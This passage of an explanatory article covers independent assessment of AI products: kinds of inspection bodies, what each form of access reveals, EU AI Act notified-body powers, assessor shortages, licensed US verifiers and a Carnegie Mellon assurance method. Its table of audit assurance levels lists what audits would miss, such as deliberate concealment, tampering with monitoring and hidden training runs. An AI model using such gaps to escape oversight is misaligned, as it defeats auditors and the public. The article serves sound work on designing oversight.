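| B | A separate unit that inspects only for its own organisation | A military test office |
| C | Part of an organisation that makes, supplies or uses such items, but also inspects for outsiders | NVIDIA's laboratory for robots built on its technology |

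A buyer who sees an accreditation mark should therefore ask which type of body did the inspection. A chip supplier's laboratory may know the supplier's chips better than any outsider, which helps it notice when a robot maker has misused them. But it has little incentive to report faults in the chips themselves.

### What each kind of access reveals

An independent assessor can still miss a fault if the maker shows it too little. Suppose the imaginary lung cancer program has five faults:

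| Fault | Access that would reveal it |
| --- | --- |
| The maker tested nobody over 80 | Documents |
| The program misses tumours behind the heart | Running it on fresh images |
| Some patients are in both the training and test sets | The training and test data |
| The program relies on a marker that one hospital puts on its X-rays | Images from other hospitals show lower accuracy; the model's internals may show why |
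| Engineers ran the final test five times and reported the best score | Test logs, or interviews with the engineers |

An assessor who only reads documents can find gaps and contradictions, but has to trust that the records are true. Running the product on test images gives an error rate that doesn't depend on the maker's honesty, provided the maker hasn't seen the images and sells the version that was tested. The test may not show why the errors happen, though, and a few hundred images won't reveal a rare one. An assessor can learn from interviews that staff skip a written procedure when a release is late, but people may not say so with a manager in the room.

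The AI Act gives a notified body access in steps. The maker must give it access to the training, validation and test data. If the maker's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after a reasoned request, and only when other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. That order suits most products, because an assessor can usually learn more about accuracy from new test cases than from millions of parameters.

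Makers worry that assessors will leak trade secrets, and assessors worry that makers will copy their test cases. A closed computing environment can address both problems because it prevents the assessor from taking the model away and the maker from seeing the test cases.

### Whether there are enough assessors

The AI Act's high-risk duties haven't started, so there are no typical waiting times or fees for AI assessments yet. It is also unclear how many notified bodies will be ready. Each country first has to name the authorities that will run the system, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks these appointments, still described its overview as a work in progress in June 2026. Notified bodies for medical devices don't have to apply for designation until about six months before the duties for those devices begin.

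The EU Medical Device Regulation is a discouraging precedent. By October 2022, about 17 months after it began to apply, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. EU legislators then postponed the deadlines for older devices, in some cases until the end of 2028. An AI maker in a similar queue could lose more from waiting than from the assessment fee. A start-up that spends €80,000 a month would spend €960,000 during a one-year wait, while unable to sell its product.

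Lawmakers have tried to reduce the burden on smaller companies. The AI Act requires assessment fees to take account of a small company's size, and the amendment that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies. Simpler documentation saves these companies money but leaves the assessor with fewer records to compare.

More money won't quickly produce more experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that many evaluators share professional and social circles with staff at the AI companies, which could give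 both groups the same blind spots. Assessing a hospital product or farm robot also requires people who know medicine or farming, and they are unlikely to come from those circles.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a frontier AI company should state one of four levels of assurance. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain:

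| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
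| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Even small hidden training runs | Unknown methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

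Stating the level would be useful in every sector, because a buyer could see whether an assessor had only read the file or had also tested the product. But PIP's fraud suggests that some inexpensive checks belong lower on the scale. Brundage and colleagues expect long-running concealment to escape a level 2 audit, and they list regular unannounced inspections only at level 4. The clue to PIP's fraud was in purchasing records that the auditors had already checked. A surprise visit and a comparison of two figures cost far less than years of continuous monitoring.

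Large AI companies can also afford these prices more easily than makers of farm robots can. For a company that sells 500 machines, a $1 million audit would add $2,000 to the price of each, and it might need another audit after a major update. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups might give up on a product if they couldn't manage even a low-level audit. A weeding robot that stays in a fenced field hardly needs a search for hidden training runs, so its assessor could spend the money on more field trials instead.

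### Licensed verifiers

American legislators have taken up a different idea, independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies licensed by a public authority to check AI systems. California adopted a licensing framework in September 2026 but doesn't require AI companies to use the licensed bodies. Connecticut will try out up to five. Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

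A licence alone doesn't change who pays the assessor, as in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for AI evaluation organisations, therefore want companies to pay into a common fund whose administrator would choose, assign and pay the verifier. An oversight body would review some verifiers' work at random, and verifiers couldn't sell advice to companies they evaluate. These rules closely resemble Gujarat's, but without the bonus for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest slipping test cases into evaluators' normal work. For example, an oversight body could send an assessor a program with five known faults and count how many the assessor reports.

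Two of the American provisions could weaken these incentives. Connecticut gives verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which makes a favourable verdict, and therefore a lenient verifier, more valuable to them. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Under such a rule, a patient could not have sued TÜV Rheinland merely for overlooking the missing gel purchases. The protection might attract more verifiers to a risky business, but it would also give them one less reason to be careful.

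An assessor also needs a way to act on bad results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules for general-purpose AI outside the US and China and found that almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. A notified body can at least withdraw its certificate, though doing so may lose it a paying client.

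### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, presents a more practical tool. It gives assessors a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each group involved, a rubric for rating the system and its development, and a report template. The groups include users and people affected by the system as well as engineers.

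They tried the method on a program that labels business documents for a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system, but say it needs larger and longer studies.

The researchers carried out both trials themselves, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for an assessor who hadn't designed it. Neither program controls a machine or makes a diagnosis. A stronger trial would give several teams the same system with known faults and let only half the teams use the method. The process is also meant to be constructive, with assessors recommending improvements throughout development. That may help a maker more than a list of failures would, but an assessor who has recommended a fix shouldn't also certify it.

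### False reassurance

Any certificate can make people less careful. PIP's implants carried a CE marking, and surgeons had no practical way to check the gel. A hospital may skip its own test of an X-ray program because another body has "verified" it, even if that body only read the maker's documents.

Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version, use and setting, and publish the limits with the result. They would also let a verifier conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company couldn't get a better verdict by withholding information. For the lung cancer program, a useful statement might be: "We ran version 2.3 on 5,000 X-rays from two hospitals. The maker did not let us see its training data, and we did not test patients under 18." A hospital with a children's ward would then know that it still had to test the program on children.
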